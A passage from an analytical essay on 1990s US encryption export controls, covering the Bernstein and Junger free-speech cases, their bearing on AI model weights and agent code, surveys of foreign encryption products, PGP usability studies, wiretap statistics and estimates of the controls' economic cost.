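Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says the State Department settled with Bernstein before the rehearing and allowed him to post Snuffle. The case history in Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, part of an archive of civil rights lawsuits, shows no settlement. Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002, arguing that the relaxed rules were still too burdensome.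 His lawyers objected, for example, that a researcher had to notify the government when posting source code online but not when printing it.

At a hearing in October 2002 the government backed away from parts of its regulations. Its lawyer, Tony Coppolino, told Patel that officials did not want researchers at conferences to e-mail them every time they changed an algorithm. He also said that publishers of books and of assembly language, a notation close to what the machine runs, did not need licences. Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the case. According to Clearinghouse, she did so on 8 July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning that the rules did not threaten him directly enough for him to sue. McCullagh (2003), in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, dated the dismissal to 15 October. Patel did not decide whether the relaxed rules were constitutional.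 Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), quoted her as saying that he could return to court if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government had kept changing the rules to derail the case. A comment reposted in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* called this a general policy in which the government answers challenges to restrictions on publishing software by saying it does not intend to enforce the law as written, and the court then dismisses the case. Patel's decision was ordinary, because courts need a live dispute before they can rule. But a promise made to one professor gives other publishers much less protection than a precedent would have.

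### Junger's course website

Junger, who taught law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department about five programs, and it ruled that four were subject to the encryption controls. It also told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic version if the code was subject to the controls. He never applied for a licence.

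In July 1998, district court judge James Gwin ruled against Junger, holding that encryption source code is too functional for the First Amendment to protect and that the export controls were lawful. Some accounts say that Junger won an injunction in 1996, but the appeals court's opinion doesn't mention one, and Gwin's is the only district court ruling it describes.

The appeals court reversed Gwin on 4 April 2000. Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. He compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and which the Constitution also protects. He wrote that the code's function did not remove this protection, but that judges should consider function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating.

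Under Martin's opinion, national security can outweigh free speech only if the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them directly. Richey had refused to consider Karn's argument that the ciphers were already available abroad, but it would have mattered a great deal under Martin's standard, because a rule that doesn't keep a program from anyone doesn't reduce any harm.

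Martin did not decide whether the export controls met the standard. The government had changed them after the judges heard arguments, so he sent the case back for Gwin to consider the new rules.

In its statement *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*, the ACLU, whose Ohio branch represented Junger, called the ruling in his case the first by a federal appeals court to extend First Amendment protection to programming languages. Karn, writing that June, counted two appeals courts on his side. The ACLU's count was right, because the Bernstein opinion had been withdrawn more than eight months before Karn wrote.

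| Ruling | Was source code protected? | Could the controls stand? | What became of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn, Judge Richey, 1996 | Assumed, not decided | Yes | Case sent back in 1997, moot in 2000 |
| Bernstein, Judge Patel, 1996 and 1997 | Yes | No | Order suspended in 1997, case dismissed in 2003 |
| Junger, Judge Gwin, 1998 | No | Yes | Reversed in 2000 |
| Bernstein, appeals panel, 1999 | Yes | No | Withdrawn the same year |
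| Junger, appeals court, 2000 | Yes | Not decided | Binding on federal courts in Ohio and three other states |

Other courts have since treated source code as speech, but that has not always helped the person publishing it. Rozenshtein describes a 2001 case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, about a program that decoded the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court in New York held that the First Amendment applied to the program's source code, but still upheld an order against distributing it because the order was aimed at what the program did and affected speech only incidentally.

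### Model weights

No court in the 1990s considered anything quite like the weights of an AI model. Object code comes closest, because machines can run it but people can hardly read it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that Patel thought object code was protected too, and that later courts have avoided repeating that view.

Rozenshtein was replying to a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which had warned the Commerce Department that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The group relied on the source code cases. Rozenshtein thinks those cases support the opposite conclusion, because they protect source code as a way for programmers to communicate with each other, whereas people distribute weights so that a computer can run the model. He illustrates this with a toy model. Anyone who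 knows basic Python can follow the program that creates it, but even a skilled engineer cannot tell what its weights mean by looking at them.

Engineers can still learn a great deal from weights by analysing them with software. If Junger's case protects whatever conveys information about programming most precisely, sharing a model's weights might be protected, since no description of a model is as exact as the model itself. Rozenshtein answers with an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing over a new padlock and letting someone take it apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. Everything conveys information about itself, so a test this loose would protect every object and every act.

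Kerr's example is a good answer to the loosest reading of Junger's case, but it does not rule out comparing weights with Snuffle. Fletcher valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and check whether a cipher was secure. Publishing weights similarly lets other researchers check claims about a model. But readers could also understand Snuffle's method from its source code without running it, which they cannot do with weights.

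Rozenshtein considers two other grounds for protection. Weights might count as scientific data, which can also be meaningless to a human reader, like the raw output of a seismograph. He replies that people mainly use weights to run a model and seldom to describe the world. Someone might also publish weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, as it did to O'Brien's burning of his draft card, but the government could still win under the O'Brien test.

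The government faces a more serious difficulty because language models produce language. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that the output of AI models is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as speech is better than letting the government decide what models may produce. His argument concerns outputs, not weights, but the two are hard to separate. If officials banned the release of a model because they disliked its answers about politics, they would be objecting to a message, and the case for strict scrutiny would be strong even though nobody can read the weights. Banning a model because it could break into computers would be an objection to a function, much like the government's objection to encryption.

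Many cases would fall between these. A model that explains how to make a poison is dangerous because of what it tells people, so its function and its message are the same. Encryption software never raised this problem, because scrambling a message expresses no view about its contents. A publisher of weights may have a better argument than Bernstein had on this point, although the publisher's argument about readability is worse.

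Rozenshtein accepts part of this. The government cannot ban a video game just because its object code is unreadable, and a limit on sharing weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to use a model. But he replies that most people use models that run on a company's computers, so they do not need the weights. That is true of someone who wants an ordinary answer from a chatbot, but it is less convincing for a researcher who needs to alter a model or a user whose request the company refuses.

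Rozenshtein claims only that there is no general right to distribute weights. The cases support this claim, but they don't establish that the government may restrict weights for any reason. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court decisions has left the federal government only "a narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech at all.

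### Agent code

Agent code has a much better claim to protection than weights do, because it is ordinary source code. A programmer can read it to learn how an agent divides a task, which tools it can call, and when it must stop and ask a person for approval. Developers can also criticise each other's designs by pointing to particular lines. Under Junger's case, communicating ideas about programming in this way is enough for the First Amendment to apply.

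Many agent programs also contain plain English instructions to the model. The *Bernstein* panel considered something similar, because Bernstein had written out Snuffle as instructions in English. Fletcher thought these were, if anything, closer to the core of free speech than the source code. She expected computers to respond to spoken commands soon, and wrote that this should not give the government unlimited power to license speech to control its function. Her opinion is no longer precedent, but it is hard to see why English instructions should lose their protection because a machine can act on them.

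Nelson's objection applies here too. Most people who download an agent program want it to do their work and will never open the files. A court following Martin would consider this when weighing the government's reasons, and a court following the New York judges in the DVD case might uphold a narrow order against distributing a program built to attack other people's computers.

The government would have more trouble showing that a ban on general-purpose agent code would reduce a real harm. The code does nothing without a model, just as Snuffle did nothing without a hash function, and the same program can book a trip or search for flaws in a bank's software. The danger depends largely on the model and the user's instructions. A rule against the code alone would burden many harmless publishers, and a determined user could write a replacement.

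### Licences with safeguards

A government that wanted to license the release of weights could do so before the courts decide whether weights are speech. Vagle argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible for a cautious government, because a scheme that satisfied the rules on prior restraint would be more likely to survive if judges later ruled that weights are speech. If they ruled that weights are not speech, the protections would still make the scheme fairer to publishers.

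The *Freedman* safeguards suggest what such a scheme would need. The law would have to specify which capabilities make a model subject to it and which risks justify a refusal, because "national security" alone left too much to officials in 1999. The licensing office would have to decide within a fixed number of days and could not avoid the deadline by referring the case elsewhere. A publisher who was refused could go to a judge quickly, and on the strictest reading the government would have to go to court itself to prove that the release was dangerous.

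These requirements would still let the government refuse a licence or briefly delay a release. The delay matters for weights because nobody can recall them once others have copies. But the deadlines might be hard to meet. Officials would have to test a model thoroughly within a few weeks, and a judge might have to assess secret evidence about what the model could do. If the government could not finish in time, it would have to let the release go ahead or ask a court for an order.

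*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If officials used such a secret framework to stop someone from publishing protected material, neither the publisher nor a judge would have any criteria for checking the decision, which is the problem Fletcher found in the encryption rules.

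## Whether the controls kept strong encryption from their targets

The appeals court in Peter Junger's case said the government would have to show that the export controls directly reduced a real harm. No court held the government to that test, so the evidence on whether the controls worked comes from product surveys, official studies, interviews and one small experiment. According to the National Research Council, the ultimate goal was to keep strong encryption away from potential targets of signals intelligence. These targets fell into three groups. Foreign governments could employ their own cryptographers. Determined private users, such as drug traffickers or dissidents, would look for a good tool regardless of the cost or the law. Mass-market users relied on whatever encryption was switched on in their ordinary software. The controls could fail against the first two groups and still work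 against the third.

### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls argued mostly that encryption was available abroad, and they counted products to show it. An early count, by the Software Publishers Association in June 1993, found slightly more foreign products than American ones. The association called these findings preliminary in its press release, which Mulivor forwarded to a mailing list (*SPA Press Release*, 1993). Researchers had not yet investigated 63 of the foreign products, and they had found only 15 foreign mass-market programs and kits that used DES. Most of the foreign market was still in hardware or hardware-software combinations.

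By October the researchers had found 264 foreign products and 288 American ones, so the foreign lead had disappeared. Walker (1993), the president of the security firm Trusted Information Systems (TIS), gave these figures to a House subcommittee. The team had collected brochures, trade articles and tips from the internet, and at least two people had checked the product literature. Walker had a stake in the result because he was speaking for the software publishers and his own company sold an e-mail encryption program that it could not export.

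Walker's team also ordered six file-encryption programs from companies in Israel, Britain, Denmark, Germany and Russia. All six arrived within days, and Walker considered them first-rate. These purchases are better evidence than a brochure, but they do not show what a customer in Tehran could have bought, because the buyer was an American company and the two German programs came from distributors in Virginia and Connecticut. A dealer in Bahrain refused to sell the team a British program because the buyer was outside his area.

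That July, administration officials objected that the existence of foreign products was not enough, and asked how much those products affected the market. Walker replied that in similar cases the Commerce Department required only proof that such products existed, and he suspected that officials would always ask for more data. He had a point about fairness to exporters, but the officials' question was better for judging whether the controls worked, because encryption products protect messages only if people use them.

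TIS continued the survey, and by March 1996 its list had 1,181 American and foreign products. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University and a successor to TIS's research group updated the foreign list. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 products from 35 countries, including Iran. At least 167 used ciphers with longer keys than DES. The researchers found most of the new entries through web searches. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid part of the cost of the update.

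In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise 17 years later. They first appealed to readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, then searched app stores and online lists. They found 865 products, 546 of them foreign, and called the total a lower bound.

| Survey | Foreign products | American products | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, June 1993 | 143 | 133 | Preliminary research, with 63 foreign products not yet investigated |
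| Walker, October 1993 | 264 | 288 | Product literature and a few test purchases |
| TIS, December 1997 | 656 | 963 | Product literature and some products obtained |
| Hoffman and colleagues, May 1999 | 805 | Not updated | Web searches and a public call for information |
| Schneier and colleagues, February 2016 | 546 | 304 | Product websites and readers' submissions |

The number of encryption products is a poor guide to how many people use encryption. The number of foreign products fell by about a third between 1999 and 2016, although the United States had dropped most of its controls and encryption had become common in everyday software. Schneier and colleagues thought fewer products were needed because the internet let people get them from anywhere.

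Schneier and colleagues also wrote that the 1999 survey showed export restrictions "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". The survey could not show this, because nobody knows how many products would have been on sale abroad without the restrictions. The 805 products did not include any American ones that the controls had kept out of foreign shops. The counts do show, more narrowly, that by 1993 a foreign buyer who wanted DES had many places to look for it outside the United States.

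### How good the foreign products were

The National Research Council's committee was less impressed by the TIS list than the critics were. At the time, TIS had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. The committee read a selection of the brochures and manuals and found that many of the foreign products handled keys badly. One Israeli product let users choose an empty key and came with a vendor-supplied "super-password". The documentation for a British product recommended a single master key for a whole organisation.

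Another British program gave the full 56 bits of protection with a long passphrase, but its manual advised only that keys should have at least six characters. The program accepted letters and digits and ignored case, so each character had 36 possible values. That allows 36⁶ six-character keys, or about 2.2 billion (roughly 2³¹). A computer testing a million keys a second would try them all in 36 minutes, compared with 13 days for all 40-bit keys. Someone who rejected American software as too weak and followed this manual could have ended up with worse protection.

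The committee thought that testing the products would have revealed more faults, since companies do not advertise their mistakes. But it published only eight examples and did not say how many of the products it examined were sound. It also had no reason to think American security programs were better on average. It cited a magazine reviewer, untrained in cryptography, who tried to open "protected" files from eight popular American programs and succeeded with four of them in less than two hours.

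The NSA tested 28 foreign programs for a joint study with the Commerce Department. In a press release, the Department of Commerce (1996) reported that some gave less protection than advertised, but did not say how many. Hoffman and colleagues, whose group had bought or downloaded foreign products for several years, judged that foreign and American products were of comparable quality on average and that both varied greatly. So a careless buyer had a fair chance of choosing a program with a flaw that the NSA could exploit, while an expert could find a good one.

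### Foreign governments

Export controls could do little to keep strong encryption from the most capable governments. The National Research Council found that major powers tended to use "home-grown" encryption, which they obtained the same way the United States obtained its own. Some foreign targets already had encryption that was unbreakable in practice. The Russian program that Walker's team bought used GOST, a Russian equivalent of DES, so Russia did not need the American cipher even for office software.

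The rules also seemed to let foreign governments legally get American help. A company could work with independent partners abroad, who would add encryption based on published research. RSA Data Security announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund new encryption software developed by Chinese government scientists. The Council thought this software might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export from the United States.

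Poorer governments were more likely to depend on encryption they could buy. The Council expected them to develop their own less often than rich countries or large corporations did, so the controls may have left them with weaker tools or none. But the Council pointed out that the hostile states of most interest to American intelligence were the least likely to have scruples about pirating software, and that one smuggled copy could be used to make any number of others. No public evidence shows how many governments bought weak products, how many pirated strong ones and how many did without.

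The controls hindered some friendly governments. Walker testified that the British Ministry of Defence was interested in TIS's e-mail program for unclassified messages to its suppliers, but TIS could not export it. The company's new British office hired British scientists to write another version from the same public specifications, using ciphers already available in Britain. The ministry could therefore still get encryption without the American program.

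### Mass-market users

The controls had more effect on people who were not looking for encryption. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide", and gave three reasons. The controls had clearly limited foreign sales of American products with encryption. Very few foreign companies offered ordinary software, such as databases or word processors, with encryption built in. And American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so the controls held back much of the encryption that people abroad would otherwise have used.

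The joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA supported the second reason. Reinsch (1996), in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, told a Senate committee that the overwhelming majority of general-purpose programs with encryption were American, at home and abroad. Most of them used keys of 40 bits or fewer so that their makers could export them freely. Officials had gathered information from 31 embassies and sent a questionnaire to about 200 firms, but only 36 replied, which Reinsch called disappointing. The low response weakens the study's estimates of lost sales much more than its finding about where office software came from. Walker, who wanted the controls lifted, himself put the American share of the world packaged software market at 75 per cent.

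Most of the products that the critics counted were separate programs, such as file-encryption programs, that someone had to choose, install, learn and remember to run. *Cryptography's Role* argued that such programs were less of a threat to signals intelligence because people used them less often than they would have used encryption built into their normal software. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* similarly said that users wanted encryption that was easy to use and part of the applications they already had. Companies, which were the most likely to put encryption on thousands of computers at once, were also reluctant to rely on free programs that had no established vendor.

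The Council qualified its finding by noting that few people used encryption even in the United States, where the law let them use any kind. Low use abroad might therefore have come from a lack of interest in security, the controls, or most probably both. The Council did not estimate how much each contributed.

The controls may have reduced the use of strong encryption in the United States as well as abroad, because vendors often gave American customers the same weak encryption as foreign ones. Similar figures for American and foreign users therefore don't show that the controls had no effect. Other countries also had controls of their own. In its press release, the Commerce Department blamed the slow growth of the market on strong export controls "both in the United States and other major countries", so even the delay caused by export controls was not all due to American ones.

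By the end of the decade, foreign companies were selling the strong encryption that exported American browsers lacked. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold WebSecure, a program that took traffic from American browsers limited to 40-bit encryption and encrypted it with a 128-bit key. Brokat, a German company, sold strong encryption to banks for their online customers. The President's Export Council subcommittee reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking. Those customers got better protection than their browsers offered without needing to know anything about ciphers. Banking was a special case, because banks had the money and an obvious reason to add encryption, but it shows that the controls were already delaying strong encryption less before the United States relaxed them in January 2000.

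### PGP and the determined user

PGP is the best test of whether availability led to use, because it was free, strong and available abroad from 1991. Few people remembered it as easy to use, although the Software Publishers Association told officials that it was "trivial to install, and simple to use". Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Jarvis and Martin that PGP was "impossibly difficult to use" for anyone but a technical expert. Dorothy Denning, who had taken the opposite side on key escrow, called it "way, way too hard for the average person". Both were speaking in 2021, but an experiment in the 1990s supports their accounts.

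*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested PGP 5.0, which its makers had given a graphical interface and promoted as suitable for novices. The 12 participants were experienced e-mail users, but none could explain the difference between public and private keys. Each played a political campaign volunteer who had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues. They had to create a pair of keys, publish the public one, find their colleagues' public keys, and then sign and encrypt the message. They had 90 minutes, the manuals, and some help by e-mail from a researcher posing as a campaign member.

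Most of the participants failed. Sheng et al., who later ran a pilot study of PGP 9, put the number who succeeded at four. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Two of them noticed at once, but the third seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted the message automatically. One participant never worked out how to encrypt anything. Of the other eleven, seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it. Another created a new pair of keys for each colleague, but the colleagues did not have the private keys, so they could not read the message either.

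The sample of twelve people was small, and an hour and a half in a laboratory is little time to learn a new idea. But the difficulty was not limited to that version. In a later study of Mailvelope, a PGP program for webmail, only one of ten pairs of users managed to communicate securely, according to SC Magazine's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study*.

These results explain why PGP did not spread to ordinary e-mail users, but they are weaker evidence about people determined to use it. Dissidents and drug dealers did use PGP, and they could spend weeks learning it or ask someone who already knew it. They could still make the same mistakes as the volunteers. Whitten and Tygar pointed out that once someone has left a secret unprotected, even briefly, they cannot be sure that nobody has read it. In a group that relied on PGP, one member's mistake could expose the others.

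This helps explain why the NSA, as Stewart Baker recalled, worried more about large software companies than about amateurs. He said officials did not expect PGP to become dangerous by itself, "but it was the beginning". Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's interagency committee on encryption, called PGP "background noise" in policy discussions and said commercial products were a much greater threat to intelligence. Former officials may be inclined to play down a program they failed to contain, but the National Research Council had heard much the same reasoning in the mid-1990s, when the outcome was still uncertain.

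Schneier and colleagues drew the opposite policy lesson from the difference between the two groups. They argued that if laws required a way for police to decrypt people's messages, clever criminals would switch to foreign products, while innocent users would be left with weaker security. They considered switching easy, as it was for experts, but the PGP experiments suggest that many people who wanted to switch would have done it badly. Schneier and colleagues accepted that such a law would catch criminals too careless or lazy to change products, but expected those criminals to make other mistakes that would get them caught anyway.

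### What police found on their wiretaps

Police wiretaps give some idea of how many suspects used encryption. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports each year on the wiretaps that American judges authorise, and has tracked encryption since 2000. There is no matching series for the 1990s, so the earliest figures describe the years just after the government relaxed the export controls.

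The wiretap record from those years suggests that criminals had not been waiting for better products. Between 2000 and 2011, investigators encountered encryption in 109 cases and got around it every time, according to The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps were foiled by encryption for the first time in 2012*. In 2012 it defeated them in four cases. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reported that investigators encountered encryption in only seven state cases and six federal ones in 2015. The state figure rose to 57 the next year, and Sophos reported that investigators could not overcome the encryption in 48 of them. The latest figures, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, are far higher.

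| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Share | Not deciphered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% | 4 of the 6 federal cases |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% | 486 |

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 608 wiretaps with encryption in 2024. That number fell by 14 per cent in 2025, but the total number of wiretaps fell by 24 per cent, so the share with encryption rose.

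Louis Freeh warned that criminals would soon use the telephone with impunity, and on these figures he was wrong for about two decades. The figures for those years also support Denning, who did not think in 1997 that the problem justified compulsory key recovery. The later increase fits Jarvis and Martin's account of how software came to encrypt people's communications without their noticing. Most of the suspects were probably mass-market users, who did without encryption when they had to seek it out and used it once it came with their telephones. Clipper's supporters had expected criminals to behave this way.

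The wiretap figures are a better test of the FBI's fears than of the export controls, since the suspects were mostly in the United States, where strong encryption had always been legal. The figures also leave out the NSA's foreign surveillance and any files on computers that police seized. Prosecutors do not all fill in the forms in the same way. The Federal Judicial Center warned in a 2021 study, quoted in Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping*, that every county prosecutor might have "a unique interpretation" of what to report. Prosecutors had sent the courts nothing for 329 of the wiretaps authorised in 2025.

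A larger problem is that police may not ask for a wiretap when they expect encryption to make it useless. The number of wiretaps fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2025, and if encryption caused some of that fall, the table understates its effect. But other things also affect the total. The Drug Enforcement Administration attributed its own large drop in 2025 to having cleared a backlog the year before. The table also does not show how many investigations failed, since police who cannot read a suspect's messages may find other evidence.

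### What would measure the delay

Estimating how long the controls delayed strong encryption abroad would require knowing what share of foreign communications used it in each year of the 1990s. Intelligence agencies were in the best position to know that share. Supporters of the controls told the National Research Council that a significant fraction of the traffic intercepted worldwide was unencrypted, but the Council did not publish a percentage or show how it had changed. Hoffman and colleagues suggested combining their product counts with economic data, and sales figures by country and key length would be the obvious data to use first.

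It is harder to work out what would have happened without the controls, but the exemptions allow some useful comparisons. A foreign subsidiary of an American manufacturer could usually get strong American encryption, while a local competitor could not. If the subsidiaries adopted strong encryption much faster than their competitors, the controls were probably holding the competitors back, but lack of interest would be the better explanation if neither group adopted it. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that a subsidiary adopted it only because its head office told it to.

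The government also relaxed the rules in steps, so researchers could compare monthly sales before and after each one. A sharp rise in foreign sales of strong encryption products after January 2000 would suggest that the controls had been suppressing demand. Researchers would also need to check whether those customers had previously used weak encryption, none, or a strong foreign product, because only the first two groups would have been easier to spy on while the controls lasted.

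Sales figures would be little help in judging whether the controls stopped determined users, who could copy PGP for free. For that, we would need records of messages that investigators intercepted but could not decrypt, including which program the sender used and where it came from. To judge the effect on foreign governments, we would need the same kind of records, which only the agencies that tried to read their messages could have kept.

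## What the controls cost and why they were relaxed

American law let people inside the United States use any encryption, but during the 1990s many used the weaker export-grade kind. In a December 1995 statement to the National Research Council, the FBI conceded that the controls had quite possibly made encryption spread more slowly and sell less at home. Software firms complained more about the customers they had lost abroad. Some of the weak encryption options they built for export were still putting web users at risk in 2015.

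### One weak version for everyone

In early 1996 Netscape offered its Navigator browser in two versions. The boxed version, sold in the United States and Canada, used 128-bit keys by default when it connected to an American server. Foreigners could also download the online version, so Netscape limited it to 40-bit keys, which it could freely export. Downloading was much more convenient than buying a box, and the National Research Council found that far more Americans had the weaker version. Many Americans therefore shopped online with encryption that Damien Doligez had broken in eight days.

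Similarly, the government let Microsoft ship Windows NT 4 with a socket for encryption modules, and Microsoft supplied a 40-bit module to customers everywhere. Americans could replace it with a stronger one, but the Council expected that many would not.

Writing a second version of a product with longer keys cost a firm relatively little. Most of the expense came from manufacturing, marketing, supporting and maintaining both versions. A database that ran on 50 kinds of computer would become 100 products. American information technology firms made about half their sales abroad, so a separate version for the home market had to pay for itself out of the other half. Corporate customers also regarded the American version as the standard and the export version as defective, so selling both drew attention to the export version's weakness. Most large vendors settled on a single version that would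 pass export review and still sell at home. Jarvis and Martin call the rules "de-facto domestic controls" for this reason.

Weak encryption abroad could hurt American companies too, because thieves look for the easiest place to break in. The Council heard about a multinational whose customer support offices in China had been burglarized. The burglars apparently copied computer files as well as paper documents. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the informal exemption for American-controlled firms did not easily cover it.

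The controls discouraged even programs that only check a user's identity, which officials had exempted. Kerberos was mainly a program of this kind, with a little code for encrypting messages as well. Most of the sites that distributed it removed all its encryption code, including the DES routine that it needed for checking identities. One company told the Council that it had removed every encryption feature from a product, including identity checks, because it expected trouble with the export rules. The company may not have known about the exemption, but the Council found that much of the industry either had not heard of it or did not believe that it would work as promised.

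### Licences that nobody could predict

Outside the narrow 40-bit exemption, firms usually did not know which products would be approved for export. Officials did not have to explain a refusal, and sometimes the law forbade them to because the reasons were classified. They also would not assure a firm that a slightly different product would have a better chance. If firms had known what would be approved, licensing might have been one more routine cost of selling abroad, like translating manuals or adapting products to foreign rules on electrical power and safety.

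A reasonable argument for deciding case by case, as the National Research Council pointed out, was that firms that know the exact limits tend to go right up to them and design around them. But this approach works only if firms trust the officials making the decisions, and these firms did not. Critics added that vague rules suited officials, who could change the policy without the publicity of changing a regulation.

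The two sides disagreed about how long a licence took. Officials' figures showed decisions within a few weeks, but officials counted from the formal application, by which time the NSA had often spent months negotiating changes to the product. One company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts assured it that approval would be a "rubber-stamp" matter, but it was still waiting more than a year later.

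Even rules that nobody defended could be slow to change. An American who took a laptop with encryption software on a business trip abroad needed a temporary export licence, and faced criminal penalties for travelling without one. The administration promised an exemption in February 1994 and issued it two years later, a delay that senior officials agreed was far too long. Under the exemption, travellers had to keep the software with them or locked in a hotel room or safe, and keep records of every trip for five years.

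Large companies could afford lawyers, but a major American bank still worried that having one US citizen work on its software in England might bring the whole program under American rules. The Council thought small companies were the most likely to give up and leave encryption out of their products. A firm started in a garage had no legal staff or contacts at the NSA, and much new work in computing began in such firms.

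The controls also discouraged good engineering. Programmers usually divide a large program into modules so that they can replace one without disturbing the rest. With encryption in its own module, a firm could have swapped a strong version for a weak one in products sold abroad, at little extra cost. But a skilled foreign customer could have reversed the swap, which worried officials. The alternative was to build the encryption into the rest of the program, which was close to writing the program twice. One major vendor told the Council that it was reluctant to use modules at all, because it feared that even a hidden interface between them would lead officials to refuse approval. Another sold a product that customers assembled from modules. It found no sensible way to make the product exportable, and ended up giving its American customers much less encryption than it otherwise would have.

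The NSA offered to discuss designs early and in confidence, but it would not promise a licence for a product that did not yet exist. The Council considered this reasonable, since the strength of an encryption product depends on how its makers build it. The firm still had to pay to develop the product before learning whether it could export it.

### How much business firms lost abroad

National security officials told the National Research Council that the controls did not hurt American firms' foreign sales. The firms said the harm was severe, and their trade groups tried to estimate it. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey by the National Computer Security Association, while the Business Software Alliance and the Computer Systems Policy Project made their own estimates. The figure campaigners quoted most came from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group,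 in 1998.

| Estimate by | Amount | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association | $160 million in 1993 | Known losses because of export controls |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6 billion to $9 billion | Revenue "at risk" because firms could not sell mass-market software with DES worldwide |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3 billion to $6 billion in 2000 | Possible losses on encryption products |
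| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $30 billion to $60 billion in 2000 | Possible losses on the computer systems associated with them |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | $35 billion to $95 billion over five years | Losses to the industry and to companies that used its products |

The estimates differ so much largely because they measure different things. Only the lowest counts losses firms already knew about. Revenue "at risk" includes sales that a firm may still make. The Computer Systems Policy Project's forecast grew tenfold when it included the computers and programs sold alongside the encryption. Including them makes some sense, because weak encryption could lose a firm the whole sale. But the larger sum measures the loss only if those customers would have gone elsewhere over this one feature.

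A study by the Economic Strategy Institute also counted losses outside the software industry. Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, summarised a newspaper report on the study for a cryptographers' mailing list. The total included indirect losses, such as the savings companies missed when security worries kept them off cheaper networks. Erik Olbeter, the study's main author, called the study the first systematic calculation by an organisation outside the high-tech industry.

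McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, passed on a news item that questioned whether the institute's numbers were just "someone's best guesses". The item contrasted them with the Congressional Budget Office's much lower estimate that compulsory key escrow would cost consumers between $200 million and $2 billion a year. The comparison was a little unfair, because the institute's headline figure of $96 billion excluded key escrow. Including it raised the total to $140 billion. The extra $44 billion over five years comes to nearly $9 billion a year, which is still more than four times the budget office's highest estimate.

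#### What counts as a lost sale

The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The possible range ran from the few hundred million dollars a year that customers spent on products used only for security to the many tens of billions they spent on all hardware and software that might usefully contain encryption.

Counting the lost sales one by one was no easier. When a foreign company invited bids for a system with strong encryption, an American vendor might decline to bid because it could not get a licence in time, or offer 40-bit encryption and lose. It might also lose to a foreign rival for several reasons that the customer never explained. Or the customer, having heard about American licensing, might never invite an American firm, so no American firm would know about the lost sale. The controls could have been decisive in all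 these cases or in very few of them.

The Software Publishers Association gave some specific cases. One company said it had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES products to a foreign firm. The European division of another estimated that it had lost half its business with banks, telephone companies, defence firms and government agencies because of inadequate key lengths. Security officials thought such figures were considerably overstated. The companies had an obvious interest in reporting large losses, but some complained to the Council only in confidence because they feared that public criticism would count against their next licence application.

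Even an accurate count of lost sales would exaggerate the loss to the country. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs*, a study for Congress, explained that programmers who cannot sell one product abroad make something else, though less profitably. Based on research on other trade restrictions, Elwell thought the national loss was probably between 5 and 35 per cent of the lost sales. If American firms had lost all of the $6 billion to $9 billion in sales that the Business Software Alliance considered at risk, the country would have been about $300 million to $3 billion poorer.

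Elwell also cited a 1995 estimate that all U.S. export controls, including those on machine tools and powerful computers as well as encryption, had most likely cost the country $21 billion to $27 billion in lost exports. The Computer Systems Policy Project predicted that the country would lose more than that in 2000 from encryption controls alone. Even allowing for the market's fast growth, that forecast looks much too high.

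#### Markets that firms might not win back

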